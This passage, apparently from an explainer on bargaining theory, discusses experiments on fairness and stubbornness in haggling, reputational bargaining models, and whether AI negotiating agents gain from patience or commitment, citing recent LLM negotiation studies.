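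Critics objected that the instructions had told subjects, in capital letters, that they would be doing the experimenters a favour by maximising their winnings. Güth and Reinhard Tietz suspected that an offer of 25% was less offensive than the near-zero offer predicted in the ultimatum game. They ran two-round games in which the predicted offers were 10% and 90%. With practice, the average offers moved towards an equal split, rising from 24% to 33% in the first game and from 30% to 41% in the second.

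According to Zwick and Mak, Binmore and his co-authors argued that people who face an unfamiliar game start with a rule of thumb that has served them well elsewhere, such as equal division, rather than with calculation. People give up the rule when it stops working, provided they have enough practice and enough to gain. They may even come to describe their new behaviour as fair.

If so, people from different societies should start with different rules, and they do. In a set of ultimatum games that Falk reports, average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% in Lamelara, Indonesia. In *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, Binmore, Joseph Swierzbinski and Chris Tomlinson (2007) gave subjects a starting rule by having them practise against computer players programmed to settle on a particular kind of split. When the subjects then played each other, they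 began with the split they had learned and gradually moved to an equilibrium of the game.

But the experiment does not rule out a role for fairness. A model in which players adjust step by step to what has just happened predicted fairly well whether the next opening proposal would be above or below the last agreement. To predict the size of the difference, Binmore and his co-authors had to add to the model a tendency to refuse unequal offers.

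People may also depart from theory partly because they don't work out what will happen in later rounds. Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, recorded which information their subjects looked up on a computer screen, and found that they looked ahead only a little. The subjects also offered only slightly less to computer players than to people, which concern for the other side's feelings can't easily explain. With training, other subjects quickly learned to reason backwards from the last round. When they bargained with untrained people, the offers were halfway between the usual level and the equilibrium.

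The evidence that higher stakes matter is weaker. Proposers seem to offer a slightly smaller share when more money is at stake, but most still offer close to half. In one Indonesian ultimatum game that Fehr and Schmidt cite, the sum was worth three months' income, and 57% of proposers offered between 40% and 50% of it, compared with 66% when the sum was a fifth as large. In an American experiment, raising the sum from $10 to $100 lowered the proportion of proposers making such offers from 83% to 74%. According to Falk, some responders in the $100 game refused offers as high as $30.

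### Haggling outside the laboratory

Students dividing money an experimenter gave them may care more about equality than people who trade for a living. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, studied bargaining over more than 25 million online listings. They found that the party with more bargaining strength typically got a better outcome, but that people often proposed the midpoint between the two sides' current positions. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, found the same habit of proposing the midpoint in seven very different kinds of real negotiation.

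Meeting halfway between two stated positions can divide the surplus unequally. Suppose the van's seller asks 6,200 and the buyer offers 5,200. If they meet at 5,700, the deal looks fair to both, but the seller gains 700 and the buyer gains 300. Neither knows the other's limit, so they can only split the difference between their stated positions. Splitting the difference therefore favors whoever opens with the more extreme demand, as long as the other side takes it seriously.

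Field studies provide less evidence about patience itself, because researchers can rarely observe how much each side minds waiting. Kim and colleagues cite the online data and a 2018 study by Attila Ambrus, Eric Chaney and Igor Salitskiy of ransoms paid to Mediterranean pirates. They consider both to be indirect evidence that at best weakly supports the idea that patience brings a larger share.

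## Can a reputation for stubbornness beat patience?

The commitments that Schelling described were mostly acts that the other party could observe, such as a bet or a public promise. Often a bargainer can't show anything like that, and the van's buyer can only guess whether the seller is someone who names a price and never moves. Game theorists use the term "obstinate type" for a bargainer who demands a fixed share and never accepts less. Such people may be very rare, but an ordinary seller can act like one for as long as she likes. The longer she does, the more reason the buyer has to believe that she is one.

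### When only one party may be obstinate

Suppose the seller is less patient than the buyer, with a discount rate of 10% a week against his 5%. In Rubinstein's game with quick offers, she would get a third of the 1,000 surplus. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that she is obstinate and insists on 900, while the buyer is certainly not obstinate. In a 1991 textbook, the economist Roger Myerson proved that she gets almost the full 900 if offers are frequent enough. Her impatience hardly matters, even if the chance that she is obstinate is far below 1%.

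*Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) explains why. The buyer will turn down her demand only if he thinks she might soon give way. Each time she doesn't, he becomes surer that she is obstinate. This can't go on forever, so by some date he will accept the 100 she has left him.

Suppose that date is a week away. An ordinary seller can then get 900 next week by holding out, which is worth 814 to her now, so she won't settle for less. By waiting, the buyer can get at most 186 instead of 100, and delay reduces the value of what he gets. With these figures, he gains from waiting only if he thinks there is at least a 4% chance that she will give way in the first 99% of that week. If she doesn't, the same reasoning applies to the first 99% of the time that remains, and so on. Each time she stands firm, his estimate of the probability that she is obstinate rises by about 4% of its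 previous value. Starting from 1%, it would pass 100% after little more than a hundred repetitions. That is impossible, so there can be no such final week, or even a final hour, and he accepts almost at once.

Offers have to be frequent because the buyer needs a chance to accept in each of these ever shorter intervals. The proof therefore describes the limit as the time between offers approaches zero, and we can't learn much from it about how quickly real bargainers would have to reply. But in that limit, a slight suspicion that one party is stubborn outweighs any advantage the other has in patience, provided the other can't raise the same suspicion about itself.

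### When both may be obstinate

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) assumed that each party might be obstinate. A party that makes an offer no obstinate type would make reveals that it is an ordinary bargainer, while the other may still be obstinate. Myerson's result then applies, and the party that revealed itself has to give in almost immediately. Each party therefore has two choices, to repeat its demand or to accept the other's, and economists call such a contest a war of attrition.

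Suppose the seller is again more patient, with a discount rate of 5% a week against the buyer's 10%. Each demands 600, and each is obstinate with probability 0.01. Whoever gives in gets the remaining 400.

An ordinary seller loses 5% of 400, or 20, for each week that she puts off accepting. If the buyer gives in first, she gains an extra 200. Waiting is exactly worth its cost to her if he gives in at a rate of 10% a week. The buyer loses 40 a week by waiting, so he needs her to give in at a rate of 20% a week. In general, party j concedes at the rate

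λj = ri(1 − αj) / (αi + αj − 1)

where αi and αj are the shares that the two parties demand. The numerator is what delay costs party i, and the denominator is what i gains if j gives in.

In equilibrium, both parties concede at these rates, at times the other can't predict. If the buyer conceded at a rate above 10% a week, the seller would never concede, so he would have no reason to wait. If he conceded at a lower rate, she would concede at once.

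The seller, who is more patient, gives in at the higher rate because the impatient buyer will keep waiting only if he has a good chance of winning soon. This higher rate helps the seller, since each week she holds out is then stronger evidence that she will never give in.

### The race to seem certain

The probability that a party is obstinate, given that it hasn't yet conceded, grows at that party's own rate of concession. If party i starts with probability zi, it reaches certainty at time

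Ti = −ln zi / λi

For the seller this is 4.6/0.2, or about 23 weeks. For the buyer it is about 46.

The two must nevertheless reach certainty at the same moment. If the seller got there first, an ordinary buyer would see that waiting was hopeless and give in. The seller would foresee this and stop conceding shortly before, but then her reputation would stop growing and she wouldn't get there first. So the slower party, here the buyer, has to make up the difference at the start by giving in immediately with probability 0.9. If he doesn't give in, the probability that he is obstinate jumps from 1% to 10%, and he then takes 23 weeks to reach certainty, the same as the seller.

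On average, an ordinary seller gets 0.9 × 600 + 0.1 × 400, which is 580. An ordinary buyer gets 400, so together they lose only 20 to delay.

They would lose much more if they were equally patient. Neither would then have to give in at the start, and each could expect only the 400 that the other's demand leaves, so the remaining 200 would be lost. Levin (2006) points out in *Bargaining and Reputation* that almost all of this loss comes from delay rather than from deals that fail for good. The parties hold out forever only if both are obstinate, and the chance of that here is 1 in 10,000.

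### Why patience decides again

The buyer could match the seller in the race if he were more likely to be obstinate. If the seller's probability of being obstinate is 1%, the buyer's would need to be 10%. The table shows the effect of making obstinacy rarer while both demands stay at 600.

| Chance that each party is obstinate | Chance that the buyer gives in at once | Chance of obstinacy that he would need to draw level |
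|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |

If the more patient bargainer has a 1 in 100 chance of being obstinate, it would be enough for the less patient one to be ten times as likely to be obstinate. If that chance is 1 in a million, he would have to be a thousand times as likely. When obstinacy is rarer, both sides take longer to build a reputation for it, and over a long enough time the faster-growing reputation overcomes almost any head start.

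So far the demands have been fixed. In Abreu and Gul's full model there are many obstinate types with different demands, and an ordinary party chooses which to imitate. A party that demands more builds its reputation more slowly. If the seller demands 800, the buyer gets only 200 by giving in, so he loses little by waiting and will wait even if she seldom concedes. Her reputation therefore grows slowly. If he counters by demanding 500, his reputation grows faster than hers, and she gives in at once with probability 60% when each has a 1% chance of being obstinate, and 94% when that chance is one in a million.

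When both are equally and very rarely obstinate, the seller wins the race if

r1 / (1 − α1) < r2 / (1 − α2)

If she demands two-thirds of the surplus, the buyer can beat her only by asking for less than a third, and she can accept that at once and keep the rest. So she can secure about 667, and by the same reasoning he can secure about 333. Abreu and Gul proved that if there are enough possible demands and obstinacy becomes rare for both parties at a similar pace, the first party's share approaches r2/(r1 + r2) and the delay disappears. Rubinstein's game predicts the same split when offers come quickly.

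Abreu and Gul's model strengthens the case that patience affects the split. In Rubinstein's game, a party that replies more slowly gets less, even if the difference is only a minute. In Abreu and Gul's model, such small differences have no effect as long as both parties can make offers often, but patience still matters because it determines how fast a reputation grows over weeks of waiting.

Abreu and Gul admit that their own theory also derives everything from something small, the chance that a party is irrational. They find this more plausible than relying on the small loss from waiting a minute, because that loss stays small, whereas a slight doubt about the other party's rationality can grow large as that party keeps refusing. This defence is fair, but it holds only if both parties have a similar idea of which stubborn demands are possible.

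### Other kinds of stubbornness

Kambe's variant doesn't need anyone to be obstinate from birth. In *Bargaining with Imperfect Commitment* (Kambe, 1999), ordinary parties make their demands first, and each may then become stuck with what it has asked for. Both parties choose demands that would tie the race and that add up to exactly the surplus, so they agree immediately. The seller's share is

r2 ln z2 / (r1 ln z1 + r2 ln z2)

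where z1 and z2 are now the chances that each gets stuck. If both are 1%, she gets 667. If the buyer's chance is 10% and hers is 1%, they get 500 each, so a reputation for stubbornness can make up for impatience. But if his chance is 1 in 1,000 and hers 1 in 10,000, she gets 600, although he is still ten times as likely to get stuck. Her share returns to 667 as both chances approach zero.

All these results assume that each party correctly predicts the other's strategy. Wolitzky (2012), in *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, asked what a party could guarantee itself if it knew only that its opponent was rational. If the party has a probability z of becoming committed, it can secure 1/(1 − ln z) of the surplus from an uncommitted opponent by demanding this share plus compensation for any delay. The share is 30% if z is 1 in 10, and 13% if z is 1 in 1,000. The formula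 doesn't include discount rates, so even a very impatient party can guarantee itself this share.

A reputation for stubbornness may also hide impatience. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a model by Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti in which one party doesn't know which of two discount rates the other has. When obstinate types are very rare, the outcome is the same as if the other party were known to have the lower rate. Suppose the seller's rate is 5%, and she thinks the buyer's may be 5% or 10%. The buyer then gets 500 even if his rate is 10%, because an impatient buyer can make the same stubborn demand as a patient one. This result doesn't hold if obstinate types may also delay their first offer, since a patient buyer can then use a delay to distinguish himself from an impatient one.

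A deadline can make patience irrelevant. In a 2016 model by Fanning, the parties have to agree by a date that neither knows exactly. If obstinate types are rare and never change their demands, the contest lasts until the deadline is close. By then the danger of losing the deal matters far more than impatience, so each party can secure about its share in Nash's solution, which for the van is 500. The model also predicts a rush of agreements just before the deadline, which experimenters have often observed.

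Other assumptions leave the split open. In Sanktjohanser's *Optimally stubborn*, stubborn people choose what to demand instead of arriving with a fixed demand. When they are rare, any feasible split can be an equilibrium. This is probably because a demand also reveals something about whoever makes it, and the other party may take an unexpected demand as a sign of weakness. Patience therefore decides the split only if stubborn people don't choose their demands strategically.

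### Stubborn conduct during the talks

Busch and Wen objected to Rubinstein that parties who can help or hurt each other while they disagree may reach many different splits. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, added a small chance of obstinacy to such games. The obstinate types in their model could follow complicated plans, such as raising their demands over time or punishing the other side for its offers.

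If the two parties are equally patient and obstinacy is very rare, each gets what it would get in Nash's game with threats. A party can secure this share by imitating an obstinate bargainer who always demands it and carries out the threat Nash recommends until the other gives in. In Busch and Wen's first example, where either party's share could fall to about 0.3, by the same logic both would act selfishly until they agreed, and each would get half.

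An ordinary party carries out its threat because stopping would show that it isn't obstinate, so there is no need to assume, as Nash had to, that it is compelled to follow through. This reasoning applies only to what the parties do to each other during the talks, so it wouldn't make the seller's threat to sell the van to the buyer's rival any more credible.

The result also depends on obstinate people announcing their plans truthfully at the start. Wolitzky showed in 2011 that the result can fail if some people claim to be obstinate, hold out for a long time, and then accept anything. If such people are common enough, the other party does better by waiting for them to give in.

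### When the other party can leave

Imitating an obstinate type helps only if the other party responds by giving in. Suppose the seller demands 750 and the buyer demands 500, their discount rates are the same as before, and they are equally likely to be obstinate. By the formula above, both give in at a rate of 10% a week, so the race is a tie and neither concedes at the start. The seller can expect 500, which is what the buyer's demand leaves her, the buyer can expect 250, and they lose the other 250 to delay.

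Suppose a dealer's offer is worth 550 to the seller, and the buyer has found another van that is worth 300 to him. According to the outside option principle, neither alternative should matter, because Rubinstein's split would give them more, 667 and 333. But if the seller convinces the buyer that she will never move, he would rather leave with 300 than accept 250, and she would get only 550 from the dealer. She does better by showing that she is an ordinary bargainer, and so does the buyer.

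Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, proved that when leaving is better than accepting the other side's inflexible demand, each party reveals itself as rational as soon as possible. The two then agree at once on the split they would reach if nobody were obstinate. The result is much the same if only one party has an alternative, or if the alternatives become available only later. So an alternative too poor to improve the split directly can still protect its holder from a bluff, in which case patience determines the split.

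The buyer's alternative of 300 would no longer deter the seller if she imitated a type that demanded 690, because he would get 310 by giving in. Fanning and Wolitzky point out that when many stubborn demands are possible, the parties tend to choose moderate ones anyway. Compte and Jehiel's result therefore matters most when there are few obstinate types and they are greedy.

Where the alternative comes from also matters. Alp Atakan and Mehmet Ekmekci studied a market in which a party that leaves has to find a new partner and bargain again. If finding one takes almost no time and equal numbers enter on each side, nobody gives in at the start. If firms expected workers to give in quickly, a firm facing a stubborn worker would do better to leave and look for another worker than to accept the demand. If both sides demanded 600 of 1,000, together they would get only 800.

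In *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026), the seller knows neither how much the buyer values the good nor what his outside option is. When stubbornness is very rare and many values and stubborn demands are possible, the seller asks for less than the larger of two figures: the lowest outside option the buyer might have, and half the lowest value he might place on the good. The buyer immediately accepts or leaves. A buyer who values the good highly therefore benefits because the seller thinks he might value it less.

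### Bluffing in the laboratory

Experimenters can test whether people imitate stubborn bargainers by using computer players that never give way. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, had pairs of players state their demands at the same time. If the demands conflicted, each player could hold out or give in while time passed. In some versions, the opponent might be a computer with a fixed demand, and players couldn't tell. Players in these versions chose the computer's demand more often than players who always faced another person.

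Some players did the reverse and opened with a demand low enough to be compatible with the computer's. An evolutionary model by Abreu and Rajiv Sethi had predicted that such people would exist. In the model, stubborn bargainers survive because careful reasoning takes effort, and a type that demands 60% can survive only if another type is content with 40%. But the players made aggressive demands more often than Abreu and Gul's theory predicts, and their conflicts lasted longer. Many others asked for an equal split even when they could have imitated the computer. The theory correctly predicted that people would bluff, but they wasted more by bluffing than it predicted.

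Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, tested Compte and Jehiel's prediction with students in Norway and Denmark. Pairs took turns making offers, and the sum lost 10% of its value each round. In two of the four main versions, a player had a one-in-four chance of facing a robot that always insisted on 70%. In two versions, either player could end the game and give each of them a third of the sum, slightly more than the 30% that a robot would leave. If everyone were rational and selfish, the player who made the first offer would get about 53%.

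The table shows the share of opening demands that exceeded two-thirds of the sum. It excludes the robots' demands and each player's first three games. With robots present, almost all of the demands above two-thirds were for exactly 70%.

| Version | No outside option | Outside option of one third |
|---|---|---|
| Some opponents are robots | 45% | 13% |
| All opponents are people | 11% | 10% |

When robots were among the players, the outside option removed most of the bluffing, as Compte and Jehiel's theory predicts. It also cut the average delay between human players from 1.6 rounds to 0.3. Without robots, there was little bluffing to remove. Around one player in ten made a greedy demand even when it was bound to fail, so there were some genuinely stubborn people to imitate. Heggedal and colleagues think the other players rarely did so because they had no shared idea of what a stubborn person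 would ask for, whereas the robots provided one.

Robots might also have made bluffing feel more acceptable, since a greedy player could be mistaken for one. To check this, Heggedal and colleagues ran a version without outside options in which players learned after each game whether their opponent had been a robot. The share of 70% demands changed by less than one percentage point.

However, the outside option did not reduce the total waste. Human pairs who had it still lost 11% of the sum, and the 2-percentage-point difference from pairs without it could be due to chance. Most of the loss came from players who left too readily. Nearly everyone who was offered less than a third left, which made sense, but many also rejected offers of more than a third.

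A dislike of being behind can explain this. Leaving gives each player a third, so it removes the inequality. A selfish player should leave only if the other demands more than 67%, but a player with an α of 1 in Fehr and Schmidt's formula should leave if the demand is above 56%. Alternatives had a larger effect than the theory allows because people used them against unfair demands as well as stubborn ones.

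Ideas of fairness may also determine what people hold out for. In a 1979 experiment by Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf, pairs divided the chances of winning a prize that was worth three times as much to one player as to the other. Agreements clustered around two splits. One gave both players equal chances, and the other gave the player with the smaller prize a 75% chance, so that their expected winnings were equal. Many pairs settled just before the deadline, and some never agreed. When the prizes were the same and only one split looked fair, every pair that agreed divided the chances equally.

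Fanning and Andrew Kloosterman let one player make all the offers, with no fixed end to the game. In Rubinstein's theory, that player should get everything. But most pairs quickly agreed on a nearly equal split, closer to equal than the usual result when the proposer makes a single final offer. Fanning and Wolitzky see this as support for the reasoning behind Myerson's result. If some people will never accept less than half, a responder who cares only about money can pretend to be one of them, and a proposer who can't tell the difference does best to offer half at once.

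## Is an AI counterparty more patient than a person?

Patience can mean three things in bargaining theory, and using an AI changes only two of them. Suppose the seller of the van leaves the haggling to an AI system, while the buyer haggles for himself. The AI seems more patient than the buyer because it doesn't get bored or have to be anywhere.

The interest that the seller loses while the van stays unsold depends on her finances, not on whether she or an AI does the bargaining. She is the AI's principal, the person or firm it bargains for. Using an AI does save her the time and attention she would spend on each further round. She can also tell the AI how much to value a gain that comes a round later, and this value may not match what she actually loses by waiting.

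Interest is negligible in a haggle that takes minutes. At 5% a year, waiting an hour for the entire 1,000 surplus costs less than 0.01. The buyer probably values an hour of his evening far more than that, so a person and an AI differ mainly in the cost of each round of bargaining.

### What haggling costs a person

Feldhaeuser, Papies and Farsky (2023), in *Who enjoys going to the bargaining table?*, estimated the cost of haggling for 556 people in Germany who had recently bought or leased a new car. Each person chose between a dealer who was open to negotiation and an otherwise identical dealer with a lower, fixed price. The researchers lowered the fixed price until the person chose it. Anyone who accepted a fixed price above what they expected to get by negotiating was in effect paying to avoid haggling.

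On average, people would pay 0.33% of the opening price to avoid haggling, or about 120 euros on a car offered at 37,000. Those who valued their time more would pay more. But only 55% would pay anything, so many people seem not to mind haggling. The 0.33% is also a rough estimate. It was 0.90% when the researchers used the discounts people expected, and slightly below zero when they told people what discounts earlier customers had got.

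These figures measure the cost of entering a negotiation, not of each round. Online sales suggest that this cost matters most when there is little to gain. *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining* (Backus and Tadelis, 2020) found that when an item on eBay is listed for less than $50, buyers are more likely to pay the asking price without making an offer. If they do make an offer, sellers are much more likely to accept it than to haggle.

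### Everything, or nothing extra

Suppose each round costs the seller 0.05 in computing and the buyer 10, which is twenty minutes of his time at 30 an hour. In the fixed-cost version of Rubinstein's game, the seller gets the entire 1,000 if her AI makes the first offer, and all but 0.05 of it if the buyer does.

In the version with discounting, the AI may not increase her share. If she and the buyer both discount at 5% a year and reply equally fast, they get 500 each, with or without the AI.

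The first forecast is too extreme to take literally, since she would also get everything if the buyer's cost were 0.06. A buyer who didn't mind haggling at all would get everything instead, because she would still pay a few cents for computing.

The forecast also assumes that nothing else presses the parties to settle. Suppose instead that each refusal carries a 5% chance that the talks collapse and leave both with nothing. Let x be the seller's gain when her AI makes the offer and y the buyer's gain when he makes it. Each side again offers the other what it would get by refusing:

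1,000 − x = 0.95y − 10

1,000 − y = 0.95x − 0.05

The solution gives her about 615, compared with 513 if rounds cost neither of them anything. The table shows how the result changes with the risk of collapse when her AI makes the first offer.

| Chance of collapse after each refusal | Her gain if rounds are free | Her gain if a round costs her 0.05 and him 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 503 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 505 | 756 |
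| 5% | 513 | 615 |
| 25% | 571 | 594 |

The buyer's 10 a round is decisive if the parties have little other reason to settle, but it hardly matters if any refusal could easily end the talks.

The buyer may also be able to leave. *The prevalence of take-it-or-leave-it offers* (Kambe, 2025) studies bargainers who pay a fixed cost per round, may walk out, and have a limited number of rounds. If they don't discount the future, every offer is a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A party whose offer has just been refused expects so little from the next round that it would rather leave, and the other party, knowing this, accepts. By that logic, a buyer who makes the first offer could credibly tell the AI to take his price or lose the sale, even though delay is costly for him. An option to quit also protected the high-cost players in Weg and Zwick's experiment.

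An AI can also reply faster, which in Rubinstein's game has the same effect as greater patience. If both sides discount at the same low rate, the seller's share is close to

Tb / (Tb + Ts)

where Tb and Ts are the times that the buyer and the seller take to reply. If he takes a day and her AI takes ten seconds, she gets 999.9 of the 1,000. But a day's interest on 1,000 at 5% a year is only about 0.14. Abreu and Gul's model, in which such differences in speed have no effect, seems the better guide here.

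### Telling an agent to be patient

The seller can also instruct the AI to be patient. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an early large language model (LLM). One copy sold an item to another, and each knew the other's limit. In one version, the researchers told both agents to be patient. In the other, they told both agents that they were busy and wanted to close the deal quickly, even at a slightly worse price.

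When two equally patient parties play Rubinstein's game, the one that goes first gets 1/(1 + δ) of the surplus, where δ is their discount factor, so δ can be calculated from the split. The seller, who always went first, got about 63% of the surplus when the agents were patient and 78% when they were busy, which implies discount factors of 0.59 and 0.28 per round.

The instruction clearly changed the price, but it may not have done so through impatience, since it explicitly asked the busy agents to make concessions. Information mattered too, because busy agents split the surplus about evenly when only the buyer knew the other side's limit. Both agents always had the same instruction, so the experiment can't show whether a patient agent would beat a busy one.

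#### Nine models and 9,840 negotiations

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, gave the two sides different levels of patience. They ran 9,840 negotiations between LLM agents, using three models each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each negotiation, a seller who can make a product for 30 a unit bargains with a buyer who can resell it for 60. The two must agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and neither gains anything if they fail to agree.

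Every agent's instructions stated both sides' discount factors, which were 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 per round. Liang and Xu calculated the game's equilibrium for each combination and compared the results with it.

In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, before accounting for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. At least one side accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2% of negotiations between copies of each provider's weakest model, but in none between copies of the strongest models.

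Of the factors the experiment varied, patience had the most influence on the split. Patience, the models' level of capability and who made the first offer together explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation, capability for 8%, and who made the first offer for almost nothing. The calculation left out which company had made the model, although this mattered a good deal. When models faced copies of themselves, buyers averaged 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

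In another 1,440 negotiations, the three companies' strongest models bargained with each other. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus when the two sides' patience differed most.

| Discount factors | Equilibrium | Model against its copy | Strongest models from different companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 0.9, seller 0.4 | 91.4% | 70.9% | 80.6% |
| Buyer 0.4, seller 0.9 | 13.1% | 40.2% | 46.1% |

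In equilibrium, switching which side is patient moves the buyer's share by 78 points. In practice, the share moved by 31 points when models bargained with copies of themselves and by 35 when they bargained with a rival company's model. Like people, the models stayed closer to an even split than theory predicts, but they responded to patience far more than the people in the 60-shekel experiment, who gave the more patient side no advantage.

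A pull towards equality doesn't fully explain the gap between theory and results. In the matches between companies, the two buyer shares in the table average 63%, compared with 52% in equilibrium, so buyers did better overall than theory predicts.

How long a model holds out also depends on more than its stated discount factor. Liang and Xu paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini, using the same set of discount factors in both roles. As the seller, GPT-5.2 bargained for 0.43 rounds longer on average than GPT-5-mini did in that role, and earned a profit of 931 compared with GPT-5-mini's 680.

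Commercial negotiating systems usually don't give their agents a discount factor. When Liang and Xu removed it from the instructions, the agents bargained for an average of 4.02 rounds instead of 3.39. They captured about as much of the surplus as before, and buyers still did best with Alibaba's models and worst with OpenAI's.

### Why the most patient instruction isn't always best

In classical bargaining theory, one discount factor describes both how an agent bargains and what delay costs. Liang and Xu distinguish economic patience, which is how little real delay costs the principal, from strategic patience, which is the discount factor the principal tells the agent to use. A round between LLMs takes seconds, but the real delay may depend on how long people take to review and approve the deal.

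If agents bargained as Rubinstein's theory predicts, a principal should always ask her agent to be as patient as possible. Suppose the buyer of the van has a discount factor of 0.90 and knows that the seller's agent will act as if the seller's were 0.99. If the agent makes the first offer, the seller gets 917, whatever her real discount factor is. The two sides also agree at once, so she loses nothing to delay.

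Real agents haggle for several rounds, and the delay makes any gain worth less to the principal. Suppose a gain actually loses 30% of its value to the principal with each round of delay. An agent that wins 600 in the fourth round brings in only about 206 in today's terms, while a less stubborn agent that settles for 450 in the second round brings in 315.

Liang and Xu tested which instruction works best by setting the other side's discount factor at 0.9 and telling the agent to use 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4. They then valued each result using the principal's real discount factor.

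When the principal's real patience was 0.9, instructing the model to use that value was best on average for sellers with all nine models, but it was best for buyers with only four. With the other five, buyers earned more when the model was told to be less patient than they really were. GPT-5-mini, for example, earned its buyers 234 more when told 0.7 instead of 0.9.

When the real discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models did best as sellers if told to use 0.9, because the extra patience gained them more than they lost through delay. As buyers, four models did best when told the real factor, three when told a higher one and two when told a lower one.

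Shorter talks explain little of what the less patient buyers gained. Lowering the buyer's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 shortened the talks from an average of 3.39 rounds to 3.09, which is worth only about 3% to a principal whose real discount factor is 0.9. The best discount factor also depended on who made the first offer. When the seller did, buyers did best with 0.7. When the buyer did, buyers with low demand did best with 0.9, while those with high demand gained little from going above 0.7. Liang and Xu don't establish why.

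Instructions matter, but the size of these gains is less certain. Liang and Xu chose the best of three settings after seeing the results, so their estimated gain could never be negative, and some of it is probably luck. A principal also can't just copy their best setting, because it varies by model. And only one side chose its instructions strategically. If both sides of the van sale told their agents to use 0.99, the side that went first would get about 503.

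### Do LLMs have time preferences of their own?

If a principal doesn't tell an agent how patient to be, the agent follows whatever tendencies it already has. Researchers have tried to measure these tendencies by asking LLMs to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, but the results have changed direction over the years.

In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less patient than people. GPT-3.5 prioritized earlier payment over everything else. Both models were more patient in languages that mark the future tense weakly, such as German and Mandarin. *LLM economicus?* (2024) also reports that every LLM it covers discounts the future more steeply than people do.

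More recent studies suggest instead that LLMs are patient. In *Artificial Finance* (2025), seven LLMs ranked near the patient end when compared with people in 53 countries. But four of the models' answers implied a discount factor above 1, which would mean valuing a later payment more than the same payment now.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire that fits a person's choices to the formula

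value today = amount / (1 + kd)

where d is the delay in days. People have a k of about 0.013, so 100 a month away is worth about 72 to them now. The LLMs had a k below 0.005, which makes it worth at least 87.

These preferences were not stable. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also asked a small model to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, when the money had to arrive within one to five years. It chose the ten-year option about half the time, although that was too late. The best commercial models made this mistake in at most 5% of cases. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that the choices of most models, including several that reason before answering, didn't fit ordinary discounting.

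*EconEvals* (2025) provides the most useful measurements for bargaining. In its tests, 16 LLMs chose between $100 now and a larger sum later on behalf of a user. Their choices implied interest rates of between 3.8% and 11.4% a year, and newer models tended to be more consistent. When the prompt stated the user's interest rate, the 15 models tested made the right choice at least 94% of the time. A capable LLM can therefore apply its principal's level of patience, and its own tendencies matter mainly when the principal gives no guidance.

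Even then, the discount rates are too low to decide a quick haggle. At 11.4% a year, delaying a payment of 1,000 by an hour costs about 0.01. Deng and colleagues' busy agents bargained as if they would lose 72% of the gain by waiting one more round, so an LLM's answers to questions about money months away don't predict how it will haggle.

### Whose patience is it?

There is a good case that an AI brings its principal no extra patience. If someone selling a van needs the cash by Friday, she still needs it by Friday when an AI negotiates for her, and an AI that held out longer would serve her badly. A dealer who can leave the van on the lot for months would be the more patient party even if he haggled in person.

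Her instructions also help only if the buyer believes them. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the researchers told each agent the other side's actual discount factor. In a real sale, the buyer would hear only a claim, which an impatient seller could also make. Liang and Xu note that nobody has tested whether their results hold when patience is undisclosed. She could try to prove her patience by waiting, as in Admati and Perry's model. The AI would make the waiting less tedious, but she would still not have the money while she waited.

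The buyer can use an agent too. Liang and Xu mention FishBargain, which haggles for individual sellers on the Chinese marketplace Xianyu. They also describe Project Deal, in which employees of the AI company Anthropic had AI agents trade their personal belongings. If a round then costs each side 0.05 and there is a 5% risk of collapse, the seller is back to the 513 she would get if rounds were free.

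The remaining difference is in the quality of the agents. In Project Deal, more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. Liang and Xu found the same when comparing OpenAI's two models, but not when comparing models from different companies. Alibaba's strongest model was highly capable, yet it kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the other companies' models.

Despite these objections, an AI still has a real advantage over a person who does their own haggling, because each round costs it very little. This probably matters most for small deals, where a person's time can easily be worth more than the possible gain. Walmart already uses AI agents to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers, many too small to justify a human negotiator. Another round costs Walmart almost nothing, but a supplier who replies personally has to decide each time whether another offer is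 worth the trouble.

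## Can an AI commit where a person cannot?

Suppose the seller of the van doesn't authorize her AI agent to accept less than 5,800, so the buyer can't talk it down to 5,700. If he knows this, he does best to pay 5,800, because the van is worth 6,000 to him. Schelling listed an agent with fixed instructions among his examples of commitment, and *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* adds the salespeople, lawyers and sports agents who bargain for others.

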